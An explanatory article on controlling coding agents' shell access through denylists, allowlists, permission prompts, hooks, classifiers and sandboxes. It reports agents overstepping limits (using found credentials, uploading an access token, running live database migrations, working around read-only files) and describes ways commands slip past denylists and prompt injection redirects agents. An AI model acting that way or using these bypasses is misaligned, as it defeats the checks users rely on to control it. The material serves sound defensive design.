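# Command lists, permission prompts and AI classifiers for controlling a coding agent's shell access

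## How a coding agent runs commands and where they are checked

A coding agent is a language model that carries out software tasks by calling tools. One of those tools is usually a shell, a program that runs text commands on the computer. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex both work this way on their users' own machines. An agent can use the shell to run tests, install packages and search a code base. It can also delete a directory or send a password file to a stranger's server, because a command normally runs with all the access of the user's account. Developers of these agents therefore put a check between the model and the shell. The check may be a fixed list of commands, a person who answers a prompt, or a second model that judges each command in context. Many products combine them.

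### From a request to the shell

As OpenAI points out, a model on its own can only propose shell commands. A separate program, the harness, has to run them. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the Codex harness does this. If a user asks for an architecture diagram in the project's README file, for example, the harness places the request at the end of a longer prompt, after general instructions, a list of the tools the model may call, and the current directory. The shell tool's entry in that list has fields for the command, the directory to run it in and a time limit.

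The model then produces either a final message or a tool call. Here it calls the shell tool, passing the project's path and the command `cat README.md`, which prints the file. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. It repeats this until the model writes a message to the user instead of another call. Bolin notes that a single turn can include hundreds of calls.

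The command gate is the part of the harness that checks a tool call before it is executed. It allows the command, refuses it, or refers it to someone else. The model can continue working after a refusal. According to Anthropic's permissions documentation, a Claude Code user who declines a command can attach a comment, which the harness passes to the model as the reason, and the model then continues. The gate may therefore have to check several commands in a row that serve the same purpose.

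The gate checks a command before it runs, so it cannot observe the command's effects. It has only the command's text, the working directory, and whatever part of the conversation the harness passes along. *One Goal, Many Commands* (Chen and Lin, 2026), a study of denylists, treats a rule as a yes-or-no function of a command and its arguments. Such a rule can test only how a command is written, which does not fully determine what the command does when it runs. If the command starts a script, most of the code that determines the effect is in another file.

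A person at a permission prompt may see little more than the command. In Anthropic's example, the prompt contains a one-line description ("Run the test suite"), the command, and a choice of answers. A classifier can be given more information. According to Anthropic, the one in Claude Code is given the user's messages and most of the agent's earlier tool calls.

Git commands make the gap between text and effect easy to see. Git is the program most developers use to track changes to code, and four of its terms come up repeatedly:

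- A *commit* is a saved snapshot of the project's files, linked to the snapshot before it.
- A *branch* is a named line of commits, which lets people work on separate changes to one project.
- A *remote* is another copy of the project that git knows by a short name, usually on a server such as GitHub.
- To *push* is to send commits from the local copy to a remote, where other people and automated systems can pick them up.

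A commit stays on the user's machine until somebody pushes it. A push command may give only the remote's short name, or no name at all, and its text doesn't show who can read the pushed code. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) notes that the same push can be routine or can leak private code, depending on where the code goes.

### Refuse, allow, refer

Chen and Lin describe a three-list design that they find, with variations, in a range of terminal-based agents. A denylist holds patterns for commands the agent must never run, and an allowlist holds patterns for commands it may run without asking. Any other command goes to an evaluator, which has traditionally been the user but is now a model in some products. The denylist comes first, so a command that matches it is blocked even if the allowlist or the evaluator would permit it.

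If a denylist omits a dangerous command, that command goes on to the next check, which may be weaker. Omitting a harmless command from an allowlist only causes an unnecessary prompt, but an allowlist entry that covers too much is more serious, because any matching command runs without review. Chen and Lin think protection depends mainly on the denylist, because people approve most of the commands they are asked about.

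Products check rules in different orders. Claude Code tries deny rules, then ask rules (which force a prompt), then allow rules, and the first match decides even if a later rule is more specific. A user who denies a whole family of commands therefore cannot allow one member of it. Docker's *Permissions*, the documentation of another agent tool, gives the order as deny, allow, ask. Rules copied from one tool to the other may therefore behave differently.

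The full sequence in Claude Code is longer. In its guide for developers who build on the product, Anthropic lists six checks for each tool call:

1. Hooks, which are scripts of the user's own, can refuse the call outright.
2. Deny rules refuse any call they match.
3. Ask rules send a matching call for confirmation.
4. The permission mode, a setting for the whole session, may approve the call.
5. Allow rules approve the calls they match. Some calls, such as reading a file in the working directory, pass here without a rule.
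6. A function supplied by the developer decides whatever remains, and can put the question to a person.

In unguarded mode, the harness approves nearly everything that reaches the fourth step. It checks deny and ask rules before that step, so they still apply. Allow rules come afterwards and therefore have almost no effect. Auto mode, now the usual starting setting for interactive sessions, keeps the written rules with some exceptions and sends most of the rest to a classifier.

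### Rules files are requests

Many projects contain a rules file, named CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, in which the team writes instructions for the agent, such as "Never push directly to main". The harness copies this file into the prompt. In Bolin's account of Codex, it becomes a message placed before the user's request. The instructions may influence which command the model generates, but the harness doesn't check the command against them as it would against a denylist.

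Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* calls files such as CLAUDE.md "context, not enforced configuration" and recommends using a hook to block an action regardless of what the model decides. According to the permissions documentation, permission rules are "enforced by Claude Code, not by the model". Auto mode is a partial exception because its classifier also reads CLAUDE.md. A prohibition in the file can therefore influence whether an action is allowed, but only through a second model's judgment.

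How well a request restrains an agent depends on the model. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) cut real coding sessions partway through and had another model play both the user and the computer from there. In one scenario, the agent needed to edit a file but got an error because the file was read-only. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra worked around the protection more often than the other two models tested, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3, which is from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. When Lim and Neo added an explicit ban to CLAUDE.md, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro completely stopped working around the protection, but Kimi K3 still did so.

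*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) tested a 278-word rules file and a gate. Agents worked on small projects with their permission prompts off, and some tasks offered a forbidden shortcut, such as an old route to a service that the documentation marked "do not use". The gate filtered network requests to a mock service, so it was not strictly a command gate, but like a denylist it used no model. In 90 steps behind the gate, agents tried to cross a boundary 5 times, 3 without the rules file and 2 with it, and the gate stopped every attempt. In 45 runs with no gate and a neutral file of similar length, forbidden requests reached the service 7 times.

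These counts are too small to show how much a rules file deters agents. An error in the run script also left the gate on whenever the rules file was in use at those boundaries, so Dhuri could not measure what the file prevents by itself. The file did change behavior. In all 5 runs without it, one agent used an access token it had found, and with the file the token never reached the service. However, Codex followed a line in the file that conflicted with the tasks, and its score on hidden tests fell from 99.0 to 67.7 percent. A rules file cannot guarantee that a particular command will never run.

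### Why an agent proposes a dangerous command

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four possible causes. In an overeager action, the agent understands the user's goal and tries to help, but goes beyond what the user authorized, such as by using a credential it found. In an honest mistake, the agent misjudges what the command will affect, such as by mistaking a shared resource for a test one or a colleague's branch for its own. In a prompt injection, instructions planted in a file, web page or tool output redirect the agent toward an attacker's goal. A misaligned model may also pursue a goal of its own. When Anthropic introduced auto mode, it wrote that it tested for this last cause but did not see it in practice.

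Anthropic also keeps an internal log of incidents. In one entry, an agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub access token to an internal computing cluster. In another, an agent attempted migrations, which are changes to a database's structure, on a live production database. Anthropic attributes both to overeagerness. Neither action needs an unusual command, since developers routinely upload files to clusters and run migrations on test databases. The danger came from what the first agent uploaded and which database the second agent targeted. Anthropic also lists a third entry under overeagerness, in which an agent deleted remote branches after misinterpreting an instruction, but this could equally be classed as an honest mistake, so the categories overlap.

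Other developers report similar behavior. Lim and Neo cite OpenAI's account of a model that copied access tokens to a remote machine to restart a stalled job, although the user had only asked it to keep the job alive. Lim and Neo distinguish overeagerness from scheming, in which a model works toward goals that diverge from the user's.

A gate should block a dangerous command whatever its cause, as Anthropic also holds, but the information needed to recognize the danger depends on the cause. To catch an overeager action, the gate needs information about what the user authorized. To catch an honest mistake, it needs facts about the target, such as who owns a branch. If the cause is prompt injection or a misaligned model, the agent's own explanation of the command is no longer reliable evidence.

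The cause also affects how to interpret a test of a gate. Chen and Lin assume an attacker who can dictate the agent's commands and has read the denylist. A list that fails against such an attacker might still stop many overeager actions, since an overeager agent does not start out looking for a gap. It may start looking after a refusal, as Lim and Neo's test with read-only files suggests.

### Misses and false alarms

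Two rates measure a gate's errors. The miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the share of dangerous actions that the gate lets through. The false-alarm rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of harmless actions that it blocks.

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 commands, of which 20 are dangerous and 980 harmless. The gate blocks 16 of the dangerous commands and 49 of the harmless ones. Its miss rate is 4/20, or 20 percent, and its false-alarm rate is 49/980, or 5 percent. Even so, 49 of the 65 commands it blocks are harmless, so about three in four of the interruptions a user sees are to legitimate work. This happens because harmless commands are so much more common that 5 percent of them outnumber all the dangerous ones.

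A stricter gate might block 19 of the 20 dangerous commands, lowering the miss rate to 5 percent. But some harmless commands look just like the three additional dangerous ones it catches. For example, the commands to delete a stale branch and to delete a colleague's unfinished work can be identical except for a name the gate has no information about. If the stricter setting blocks 147 harmless commands, the false-alarm rate triples to 15 percent. A gate that refuses everything has no misses but is useless, while one that allows everything has no false alarms. Lowering both rates together requires better information or better judgment, which a stricter setting doesn't provide.

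Anthropic's classifier shows the opposite trade, with fewer false alarms but more misses. Its fast first stage, told to block when in doubt, missed 6.6 percent of a set of real overeager actions and blocked 8.5 percent of ordinary traffic. A slower second stage then reconsidered the actions the first had flagged, which cut false alarms to 0.4 percent but raised misses to 17 percent.

### Limits on effects

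A sandbox is a set of limits, enforced by the operating system, on the files and network addresses that a command can reach. A write to a forbidden directory fails however the command is phrased, so the sandbox doesn't have to judge the command by its text. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* adds that the limits also cover any scripts and programs the command starts, which a gate that checks only a single line may miss. Course slides from UT Austin distinguish what the agent can touch from when it must ask. OpenAI's *Local shell* guide advises developers who build their own harness to sandbox execution or add strict allowlists and denylists before passing a command to the shell.

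According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, does not run on native Windows, and covers only shell commands. The agent's file-editing tools and any hooks run outside it. Bolin writes that Codex likewise applies its sandbox to its own shell tool, while tools from outside servers must enforce their own limits.

A sandbox also applies the same limits regardless of what the user wanted. By default, a sandboxed command in Claude Code may write anywhere in the working directory, so it can destroy a day's uncommitted work there without violating those limits. Some legitimate commands also fail inside the sandbox, and the agent may ask to run them again outside it. That request goes back to a gate, which is an allow rule, a person or a classifier in Claude Code, depending on the settings, and a second agent in Codex's Auto-review setting.

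## How pattern rules decide on a command

A pattern rule pairs a pattern with a verdict. The pattern describes command text, such as anything that begins with `npm test`, and the verdict is to run the command, refuse it or ask the user. (npm is a JavaScript package manager, and `npm test` runs a project's tests.) The harness can apply the rule without a model.

### From command text to verdict

Coding tools differ in the details, but most follow roughly these steps:

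1. The harness takes the command as the model wrote it.
2. If the line contains several commands, the harness splits it into parts.
3. It compares each part with the rules.
4. If rules with different verdicts match the same part, an order of precedence settles which one counts.
5. It combines the verdicts on the parts, normally by taking the strictest.
6. If no rule matches, it applies a default, which is often to ask the user.

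The harness needs the second step because a shell accepts several commands on one line. In `npm test && npm publish`, the `&&` makes the shell run the second command if the first succeeds. `npm publish` uploads the project to a registry, where others can install it. If the harness treated the line as a single string, a rule allowing anything that begins with `npm test` would also allow the upload.

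Claude Code splits a line at `&&`, `||`, semicolons, pipes, line breaks and a few similar separators. According to Anthropic, the line runs without a prompt only if every part passes. A deny or ask rule applies if any part matches, even inside a loop. Claude Code also strips certain wrappers, which are programs that only start another command, so a rule for `npm test` also covers `timeout 30 npm test`, which stops the tests after 30 seconds. If a command sends its output to a file, Claude Code checks that file against its rules for editing files. It asks for approval when it cannot fully parse a command, and always asks about commands longer than 10,000 characters.

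Codex splits fewer lines. OpenAI's *Rules* explains that Codex splits a script only when it consists of plain words joined by `&&`, `||`, `;` or `|`. If the script contains more advanced features, such as variables or loops, Codex compares the whole script with the rules as one item. An allow rule for `npm test` then doesn't approve a longer script just because `npm test` appears in it.

Checking the parts of a command separately can miss a danger that comes from combining them. Changing the directory and running a read-only git command are both normally harmless, but git can execute scripts stored in the new directory. Claude Code therefore has an extra check that prompts for this combination in Manual mode, where a person answers the prompts.

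### Five ways to compare text

The command `git diff README.md` shows uncommitted changes to one file. Each rule in this table matches the command, but the rules test different parts of its text.

| Method | Example pattern | What the pattern tests | What else matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| First word | `git` | The program's name | Every other git command |
| Prefix | `git diff` | The first two words | `git diff` with any files or options after it |
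| Wildcard | `git diff *` | The fixed text before the `*` | The same commands as the prefix, in this case |
| Regular expression | `^git diff \S+$` | The whole text, with exactly one argument after `diff` | `git diff` with a different single argument |
| Substring | `diff` | Whether these four letters appear anywhere | `echo different`, which only prints a word |

Prefix matching has to identify where a word ends. Codex compares lists of arguments, so each word in the pattern must equal the word in the same position of the command. A position in the pattern can also hold alternatives, such as `view` or `list`. In Cursor's *permissions.json reference*, the entry `git` matches `git status` but not `gitk`, which is a different program. In Claude Code, a space before the wildcard marks the end of the word, so `ls *` matches only the file-listing command `ls`, while `ls*` also matches `lsof`,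 which lists open files.

A rule's matches also depend on where the wildcard is. `git log *` covers one git subcommand, but `git * main` covers any subcommand as long as the line ends in "main". Claude Code warns at startup about allow rules like the second one.

Regular expressions, a notation for text patterns, can be much more precise. JetBrains, whose Junie agent accepts exact commands or regular expressions, gives an example that works like the one in the table. Regular expressions are also easy to get wrong. Zed is a code editor with a built-in agent, and its *Tool Permissions* documentation recommends marking word boundaries so that a rule for the deletion command `rm` does not match "storm". Zed ignores capitalization by default but Cursor's terminal allowlist does not, so even a correct pattern may need changes when a user moves it to another tool.

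### Rule formats and precedence

A Claude Code rule has a tool name followed by a pattern in parentheses, as in `Bash(npm test *)`. The user puts the rule in a deny, ask or allow list. A Codex rule has a list of words, a decision and an optional written justification, which Codex may show in a prompt or a refusal. Codex rules control which commands may run outside its sandbox, so "allow" has a narrower meaning than in Claude Code.

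OpenCode's documentation describes a single ordered list in which each entry has an action such as `shell`, a pattern, and an effect (allow, ask or deny). Cursor's terminal list contains only commands that may run without approval. In VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, the user sets a command or regular expression to true or false. According to Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions*, false means that the command needs approval, so it doesn't block the command by itself.

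| Tool | Pattern type | Which rule prevails | Strictest verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Wildcard | Deny, then ask, then allow | Refuse |
| Codex | Prefix of the argument list | The strictest match | Refuse |
| OpenCode | Wildcard | The last match in the list | Refuse |
| Cursor terminal list | Mainly prefix | No conflict, since every entry allows | None; the list only allows |
| VS Code | Command or regular expression | False over true | Ask |
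| Zed | Regular expression | Built-in rules, then deny, confirm, allow | Refuse |

OpenCode is the only tool in this table where a rule's position in the list can outweigh its strictness. Users are meant to write a broad rule first and its exceptions after it. For a chained command, OpenCode still takes the strictest verdict across the parts. If no rule matches, it asks, but this rarely matters for shell commands because every agent starts with a base rule that allows everything. A user who writes no rules therefore gets few prompts.

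Rules can also come from several files. In Claude Code, a deny rule in any settings file overrides an allow rule in another. Cursor ranks the sources, with a team administrator's settings first, then the `permissions.json` files, then the list in the application. Cursor combines the user's `permissions.json` with the project's, but a terminal list in either file replaces the application's list.

In VS Code sessions that use Microsoft's Copilot harness, the harness may approve a read-only or sandboxed command before the written rules apply, so a matching `false` rule has no effect. Microsoft calls terminal auto-approval "a best-effort convenience, not a security boundary", and Cursor describes its allowlists in similar terms.

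### Four commands and one rule set

Suppose a Claude Code user in Manual mode writes three rules:

- Deny `npm publish *`
- Ask `npm install *`
- Allow `npm test *`

The agent then proposes four ordinary commands.

| Command | Matching rule | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| `npm test` | Allow | Runs |
| `npm install express` | Ask | Prompts the user |
| `npm run build` | None | Prompts the user |
| `npm test && npm publish` | Allow for the first part, deny for the second | Refuses the whole line |

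The first command matches even though nothing follows `npm test`, because a final wildcard after a space also covers the bare command. The second and third both lead to a prompt, but in auto mode the third would go to the classifier instead. The fourth verdict applies to the whole tool call, so the tests don't run either, although the agent can propose them again separately.

Now suppose the user gets tired of prompts and adds a fourth rule at the end, which allows `npm *`. With equivalent rules in each tool's own format, the documented orders of precedence give these results:

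| Tool | `npm install express` | `npm publish` |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Prompts | Refuses |
| Codex, outside the sandbox | Prompts | Refuses |
| VS Code | Prompts | Prompts |
| Docker's agent tool | Runs | Refuses |
| OpenCode | Runs | Runs |

Docker applies allow rules before ask rules, so the new rule removes the prompt for installing packages but not the ban on publishing. OpenCode follows the last matching rule, which is the new one for both commands, so both restrictions are lost. Moving the new rule to the top of the list would restore them. OpenCode also has policies, which are separate from the rules and can turn an allow or ask verdict into a refusal regardless of rule order.

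### Guard scripts

Some checks are too complicated for a single pattern. For these, a user can write a guard script and register it as a hook, which the harness runs before the command. Anthropic gives an example that blocks `rm -rf`, a command that deletes a directory and everything in it without asking:

1. The agent proposes a shell command, and the harness prepares a description of the call in JSON, a structured text format.
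2. The harness checks whether the hook applies to this tool. An optional filter can narrow the hook further, here to commands that match `rm *`.
3. The script receives the description, extracts the command and searches it for the text `rm -rf`.
4. If it finds that text, it prints a "deny" verdict. Otherwise it prints nothing.
5. The harness blocks a denied call and gives the model the reason.

If the script prints nothing, Claude Code still checks the command against the ordinary rules. A hook can also return "allow", but Claude Code still applies its deny and ask rules afterwards. A hook's refusal overrides any allow rule. Anthropic therefore suggests hooks for users who want to allow all shell commands except a few. That setup is a denylist, so any command the script fails to recognize will run.

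Anthropic's example uses a substring test, but a hook script can contain any logic, including a list of regular expressions. It can inspect the full command before the harness splits it. It can also send the command to a model, in which case it is no longer a fixed rule.

The optional filter in the second step is less dependable than the script. Anthropic calls it best-effort and recommends permission rules for a strict ban. When the harness can't determine which commands a line would run, it runs the hook anyway, so the script must be able to handle input that the filter was meant to exclude.

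A guard can also break. If a Claude Code hook calls a tool on an outside server and that server is unavailable, the harness records an error and continues with the command. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) describes regular-expression guards for Claude Code and Cursor. Its Cursor hook is set to "fail closed", meaning that it blocks the command if the check itself breaks. This is safer, but a bug in the script can then stop all work in the shell.

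Each pattern in that set comes from a class of past attacks on the software supply chain, the packages and build tools that a project depends on. One pattern blocks changes to git's global configuration, and another blocks installing a package from an arbitrary commit. The patterns apply to every agent in the system, including those that delegate work to others. After a delegated task, a second scan checks the lines the agent added to the code. Basing each pattern on past attacks makes its purpose clear, but the list may miss a new kind of attack.

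Few studies measure how accurate such guards are. Dhuri's small test also used a gate without a model, but that gate filtered network requests rather than commands.

### Who writes the rules

Tool developers write some of the rules. Claude Code has a built-in set of read-only commands that normally run without a prompt. Users can't edit the set, but they can add ask or deny rules for commands in it. Zed has a few built-in rules against deleting critical directories, such as the user's home directory, and no setting can override them.

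Project teams write many more rules and often publish them with their code. Chen and Lin collected 1,709 denylists from GitHub, containing 13,332 rules, or about eight per list. They found gaps in most of the lists. Organizations can also add rules centrally. In Claude Code, a deny rule in the managed settings applies even if a developer's own settings allow the command.

Users also create rules by choosing an option such as "don't ask again" at a permission prompt. If the tool saves the exact command as the rule, the user will soon see another prompt for a slight variation, but if it saves only the first word, the rule may allow far more than the user intended.

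When a user permanently approves a command, OpenCode uses a table of about 130 commands to decide how many words of it to keep in the saved rule. It keeps two words for git, so permanently approving one commit creates the rule `git commit *` rather than a rule for all of git. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven agents, reports that a language model generated the table. For a chained command, Claude Code saves a separate rule for each part that needed approval, up to five. Codex may propose a prefix of its own, which OpenAI advises users to review carefully before accepting.

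A downloaded project's author could use its rules to grant the agent extra permissions. Claude Code therefore ignores a project's allow rules until the user accepts a dialog that lists them. It applies the project's deny and ask rules immediately because these can only restrict the agent. Codex does not load any of a project's rules until the user trusts the project's configuration.

Hooks deserve at least as much care, because a hook is usually a program that runs on the user's machine. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026) lists an unreviewed hook among the ways that work with agents can fail.

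### The advantages of fixed rules

A pattern rule always gives the same result for the same command text. Cursor's *Run Modes* recommends the product's Allowlist mode to users who want "deterministic behavior", and warns that its classifier can allow commands it should block and block commands it should allow. A pattern rule also doesn't take the conversation as input, so instructions planted in a web page may change which command the agent proposes, but not how the rule treats that command.

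The same command and rules could still produce a different decision after a software update. In version 2.1.257, for example, Claude Code began checking the files from which a command takes its input.

Rules also take almost no time or computing power to run. *ParseGap* (2026) measured the total time that different gates spent checking commands during a task, over 190 runs with each gate. The median was 1.19 milliseconds for one rule-based gate, 2.05 milliseconds for another, and about 5.8 seconds for a gate that used a language model. Users may not mind a few seconds per task, but each check by a model also uses computing power that somebody has to pay for.

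Products often use rules so that fewer commands need to go through a classifier. In Cursor's Auto-review mode, commands on the allowlist run immediately, and the others go to the sandbox or the classifier. Claude Code's auto mode keeps narrow allow rules, such as one for `npm test`, but suspends broad ones that would let the agent run arbitrary code. Its users can also send every shell command to the classifier, which Anthropic describes as trading speed for coverage.

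People can read a rule file before any command runs. A team can keep it in version control, discuss changes to it and see who made them. Codex rules can include examples of commands that should and should not match, and Codex checks these examples when it loads the rules. A separate Codex command shows the verdict on a given command line and the rules that produced it. Zed has a similar tester in its settings. An auditor can use these tools to check a policy without running an agent.

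## What denylists miss

A denylist rule matches the text of a command, but the harm comes from the command's effect, and many different commands can have the same effect. Suppose a team wants to stop an agent from printing a project's `.env` file, which holds settings and often passwords. One project that Chen and Lin found on GitHub has six rules for this, each blocking a different common command that prints or searches text. Many other commands can print the same file, including some designed mainly for other purposes. An agent can print the file even when every command works as its manual describes and the harness applies all six rules correctly.

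### How text and effect come apart

An alias is a short name that the shell replaces with a longer command. Developers often define aliases for commands they type frequently, such as the one that pushes commits to a remote. If the agent uses the alias, a rule written for the full command won't match. The harness can correct for this only if it has the alias's definition. According to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, Claude Code translates the common aliases in PowerShell, Microsoft's shell, before it applies the rules, so a rule for `Get-ChildItem`, which lists files, also covers its alias `dir`.

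Denylists also miss commands stored in files. Most build tools have a task that deletes old build files, and the agent runs it by name. The deletion command is in a configuration file, which the harness doesn't check against the denylist. Agents also write their own helper scripts, and the command that runs one may show only the file's name.

Wrappers can also hide the program that a rule names. Claude Code strips only a fixed set of wrappers, and that set doesn't include the tools that run a command inside a project's development environment. A deny rule for a program doesn't match when one of these tools starts it.

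An interpreter is a program that runs code in a language such as Python or JavaScript. These languages have their own functions for deleting files and opening network connections, so a few lines of Python can delete a directory without the word `rm` appearing. A team could deny the interpreter, but an agent on a Python project needs it for much of its work.

Some commands read a file without naming it. Anthropic's documentation warns that a deny rule for reading a file doesn't cover a text search of the directory that contains it. If a developer asks the agent where the project uses a certain setting, the search may print a line from the denied file. The documentation also states that a deny rule "isn't a security boundary around the program" and recommends a sandbox for enforcing file and network limits.

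### When a list fully blocks an operation

To count the gaps in a denylist, Chen and Lin first had to define what it is supposed to block. They define an operation by its effect, such as deleting a file or showing a file's contents on the screen. Two commands perform the same operation if they have the same effect, even if they look different or work differently.

A denylist targets an operation if it blocks at least one command that performs the operation. It fully blocks the operation only if it blocks every command on the machine that can perform it, with any arguments. Otherwise, the list has a gap.

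Under this definition, a denylist has a gap when it blocks some, but not all, of the commands that can do the same thing. If five commands can delete a certain file, a list that blocks between one and four of them has a gap. A list that blocks none has no gap, because it may not be meant to prevent deletion. The definition avoids counting every harmless omission as a failure, but it also means that a list with one rule against deletion does worse than an empty list.

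Whether a denylist fully blocks an operation also depends on the machine. A list that does so today may stop doing so when somebody installs a new program.

### Gaps in 1,709 lists

Chen and Lin collected their lists from GitHub projects that use Claude Code, Codex or OpenCode. They found 24,453 repositories with a Claude Code denylist and sampled 1,000 of them at random. They also collected 573 lists for OpenCode and 136 for Codex, whose denylist feature was still experimental. Most of the projects are small. Only 80 have 100 or more stars (bookmarks from GitHub users), and 11 of those have at least 1,000.

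The study covers seven file operations: reading, writing, creating, deleting and copying a file, and changing its permissions or its owner. A language model proposed which operations each command might perform. Chen and Lin then ran the commands in a sandbox and counted an operation only if it had the expected effect, such as the file being gone after a deletion. A wrong guess by the model could therefore make them miss a gap, but not report one that didn't exist.

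For each of the seven operations, between 69.0 and 98.6 percent of the denylists that target it leave at least one gap. The most popular projects had the lowest share of lists with gaps for four of the operations. Their share never fell below 44.4 percent, although 11 lists are too few to support firm conclusions. No agent's users did consistently better than users of other agents.

Chen and Lin also counted how many commands an author would have to add to close the gap for each operation:

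| Operation | Average number of commands to add | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a file | 217 | 200–222 |
| Creating a file | 98 | 63–180 |
| Writing to a file | 97 | 5–106 |
| Deleting a file | 54 | 38–58 |
| Copying a file | 39 | 27–40 |
| Changing the owner or group | 11 | 7–12 |
| Changing permissions | 3 | 1–13 |

Reading is the hardest to block, since almost any program that processes text can also print it. Even the best of the incomplete lists lacked 200 commands that can read. Changing permissions is much easier to block, and a careful author might manage a complete list. Closing every gap in a list would take 180 more commands on average and 603 in the worst case. The average is lower than for reading alone, presumably because many lists don't try to block reading.

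The count of 217 may include several forms of the same program. Elsewhere, Chen and Lin sort the commands that can get past a list into two groups, which together contain only 144. Either number far exceeds the eight or so rules in a typical list.

The percentages give the share of lists with at least one gap, so they are not miss rates. If an agent nearly always deletes files with the best-known command, a list that blocks that command will stop most deletions, even if 54 other commands can also delete files. But the attacker in Chen and Lin's threat model has read the list and can choose any of the 54.

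The study has other limits:

- It covers only files. Chen and Lin left out network operations, such as sending data to a server, because testing them would have required simulated servers. The results therefore give no figure for rules against `git push`.
- All tests ran on one Debian Linux image with its standard tools. A Mac has a different set of commands, and so does a developer's laptop with years of installed software.
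- Chen and Lin inferred the authors' intentions from their rules. An author who bans one deletion command may only want to prevent its careless use, without trying to stop every deletion. The study would still count a gap.
- The language model probably didn't think of every command. Chen and Lin therefore treat their counts as lower bounds.

The third limit could make the problem look worse than it is, while the fourth makes it look less serious. Neither changes the finding that a complete denylist of commands that read files would need hundreds of entries.

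### Why authors leave gaps

Chen and Lin tested three explanations. The first is that list authors don't know the commands they leave out. To test this, Chen and Lin ranked commands by how many Debian users have them installed. For six of the seven operations, less popular commands were more likely to get past a list. The exception was deletion, where popularity made almost no difference.

The second explanation is that list authors deliberately leave out commands with several uses, because the agent needs them for harmless work. Commands that can perform more than one of the seven operations got past a median of 664 lists, compared with 281 for commands that perform only one. The difference is statistically significant but small by the usual standard for the measure used. It may also have a simpler cause, since a command that can perform three operations has three chances to get past a list,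 whatever the list's author intended. The result shows that versatile commands account for many gaps, but not that authors left them out on purpose.

Chen and Lin concluded that people who write denylists mostly miss commands "documented in plain sight", which counts against the third explanation, that some commands have hidden abilities. They checked this against TLDR pages, short community-written summaries of each command's most common uses. If hidden abilities were the main cause, most gaps should come from commands whose summaries don't mention the operation. But 40.1 percent of the commands whose summaries mention an operation could get past a list that targets it, compared with 5.7 percent of the others.

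This comparison is weaker than it looks because commands whose summaries mention reading files are more likely to be able to read them, so we would expect a higher rate in that group. The second group could also still contain many of the gaps if it is much larger. The figures do show that someone writing a denylist could find many missing commands by reading short public summaries. But doing that for every program on a machine is a lot of work for a settings file, and they would have to repeat it as the software changes.

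### A gap in auto mode's built-in list

Denylists written by tool developers also have gaps. Claude Code's auto mode decides which allow rules to suspend by using a built-in list of commands that can run arbitrary code, such as interpreters, shells and package managers' script runners. Chen and Lin call this list a denylist because it overrides the allowlist, although the harness sends the listed commands to the classifier instead of refusing them.

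Anthropic doesn't publish its denylist in the form Chen and Lin needed, so they worked out its contents by experiment. They found that it omitted a standard text-processing program that comes with practically every Unix-like system and can start a shell to run any command. Chen and Lin reported the gap to Anthropic, which was still reviewing it when they wrote their paper.

In auto mode, a command that matches no allow rule normally goes to the classifier anyway, so the omission matters mainly if the user has allowed the text-processing program, perhaps because it seemed harmless. That allow rule would then let through the kind of command that the built-in list was meant to send for review.

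### Cursor's denylist

Until July 2025, users of the code editor Cursor could let its agent automatically run any command that didn't match a denylist they wrote. No person or classifier then checked the command, so anything the list should have blocked but missed ran immediately.

That month, tumeden described an accidental gap in a denylist in *Agent Bypasses Denylist*, a post on Cursor's user forum. The user's long denylist included npm because the agent kept starting the project's server when nobody wanted it to. The agent still started the server, using a command that set a configuration variable before calling npm. The rule apparently failed because npm was no longer the first word on the line. Setting a variable this way is ordinary shell usage, and the post contains no evidence of an attacker or of an agent trying to avoid the list.

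Claude Code's deny and ask rules now match a command regardless of which variables the line sets first, while its allow rules ignore only a few variables that Anthropic considers safe. This difference makes sense because matching too much is a worse mistake for an allow rule than for a deny or ask rule.

Deliberate attacks on Cursor's list were even easier. Information Security Buzz reported in July 2025 that Mustafa Naamneh and Micah Gold of the security company Backslash had found at least four ways for a compromised agent to run forbidden commands. By their account, Cursor first replied that a more careful user could have closed most of these gaps, for example by adding the shells to the denylist. The researchers answered that the design was at fault, because no user can be careful enough to write a perfect list.

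They also argued that for every command on a Cursor denylist, there are infinitely many unlisted commands that behave the same way. This goes further than Chen and Lin's count because it includes different spellings of one command as well as different programs. A harness can catch some of these spellings by converting commands to a standard form before comparing them with the rules, but this doesn't help with programs that are missing from the list.

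Cursor confirmed that it would retire the denylist in version 1.3, which came out later that month. Cursor's *Changelog* lists "removing denylist (in favor of allowlists) for auto-run" as a security improvement. A user named positron reported in *Executes commands without permission* that the agent had still deleted a file without authorization in the new version. Someone on the forum asked positron to compare the command with the allowlist, but the report doesn't show whether an allowlist entry had permitted it.

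Cursor's editor used to rely on a denylist as the main check on automatic commands, but none of its current run modes relies on one. A separate protection still stops the agent from deleting files automatically, including with `rm`, and users can describe in plain English what the classifier should lean toward blocking. Cursor's command-line documentation still describes deny rules, which match the first word of a command and override allow rules.

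### An older warning

System administrators knew about this problem long before coding agents existed. On Unix-like systems, the program sudo lets a user run commands with the rights of another account, usually the administrator's. It can be configured to permit every command except a few. The sudo manual on Arch Linux's website warns that subtracting commands is "generally not effective", because a user can run a copy of a forbidden program under another name. It tells administrators to consider such restrictions "advisory at best" and to back them up with policy.

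The advice is at least two decades old. In *the !*, a message to the sudo mailing list, Long (2002) quoted a similar warning from a security document and asked how else to write the rule.

The sudo manual describes a partial remedy called intercept, which can check each new program just before it starts, even if a shell or an editor starts it. This catches many commands inside scripts and wrappers that a check of the original line would miss. However, some programs don't work properly with intercept turned on, and it can't stop a shell itself from reading or writing sensitive files. The check also still relies on the program's name and arguments.

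### Do denylists stop accidents?

The sudo manual discusses users who want to get around a restriction. A coding agent usually isn't trying to do that, so even a short denylist could stop many of its mistakes.

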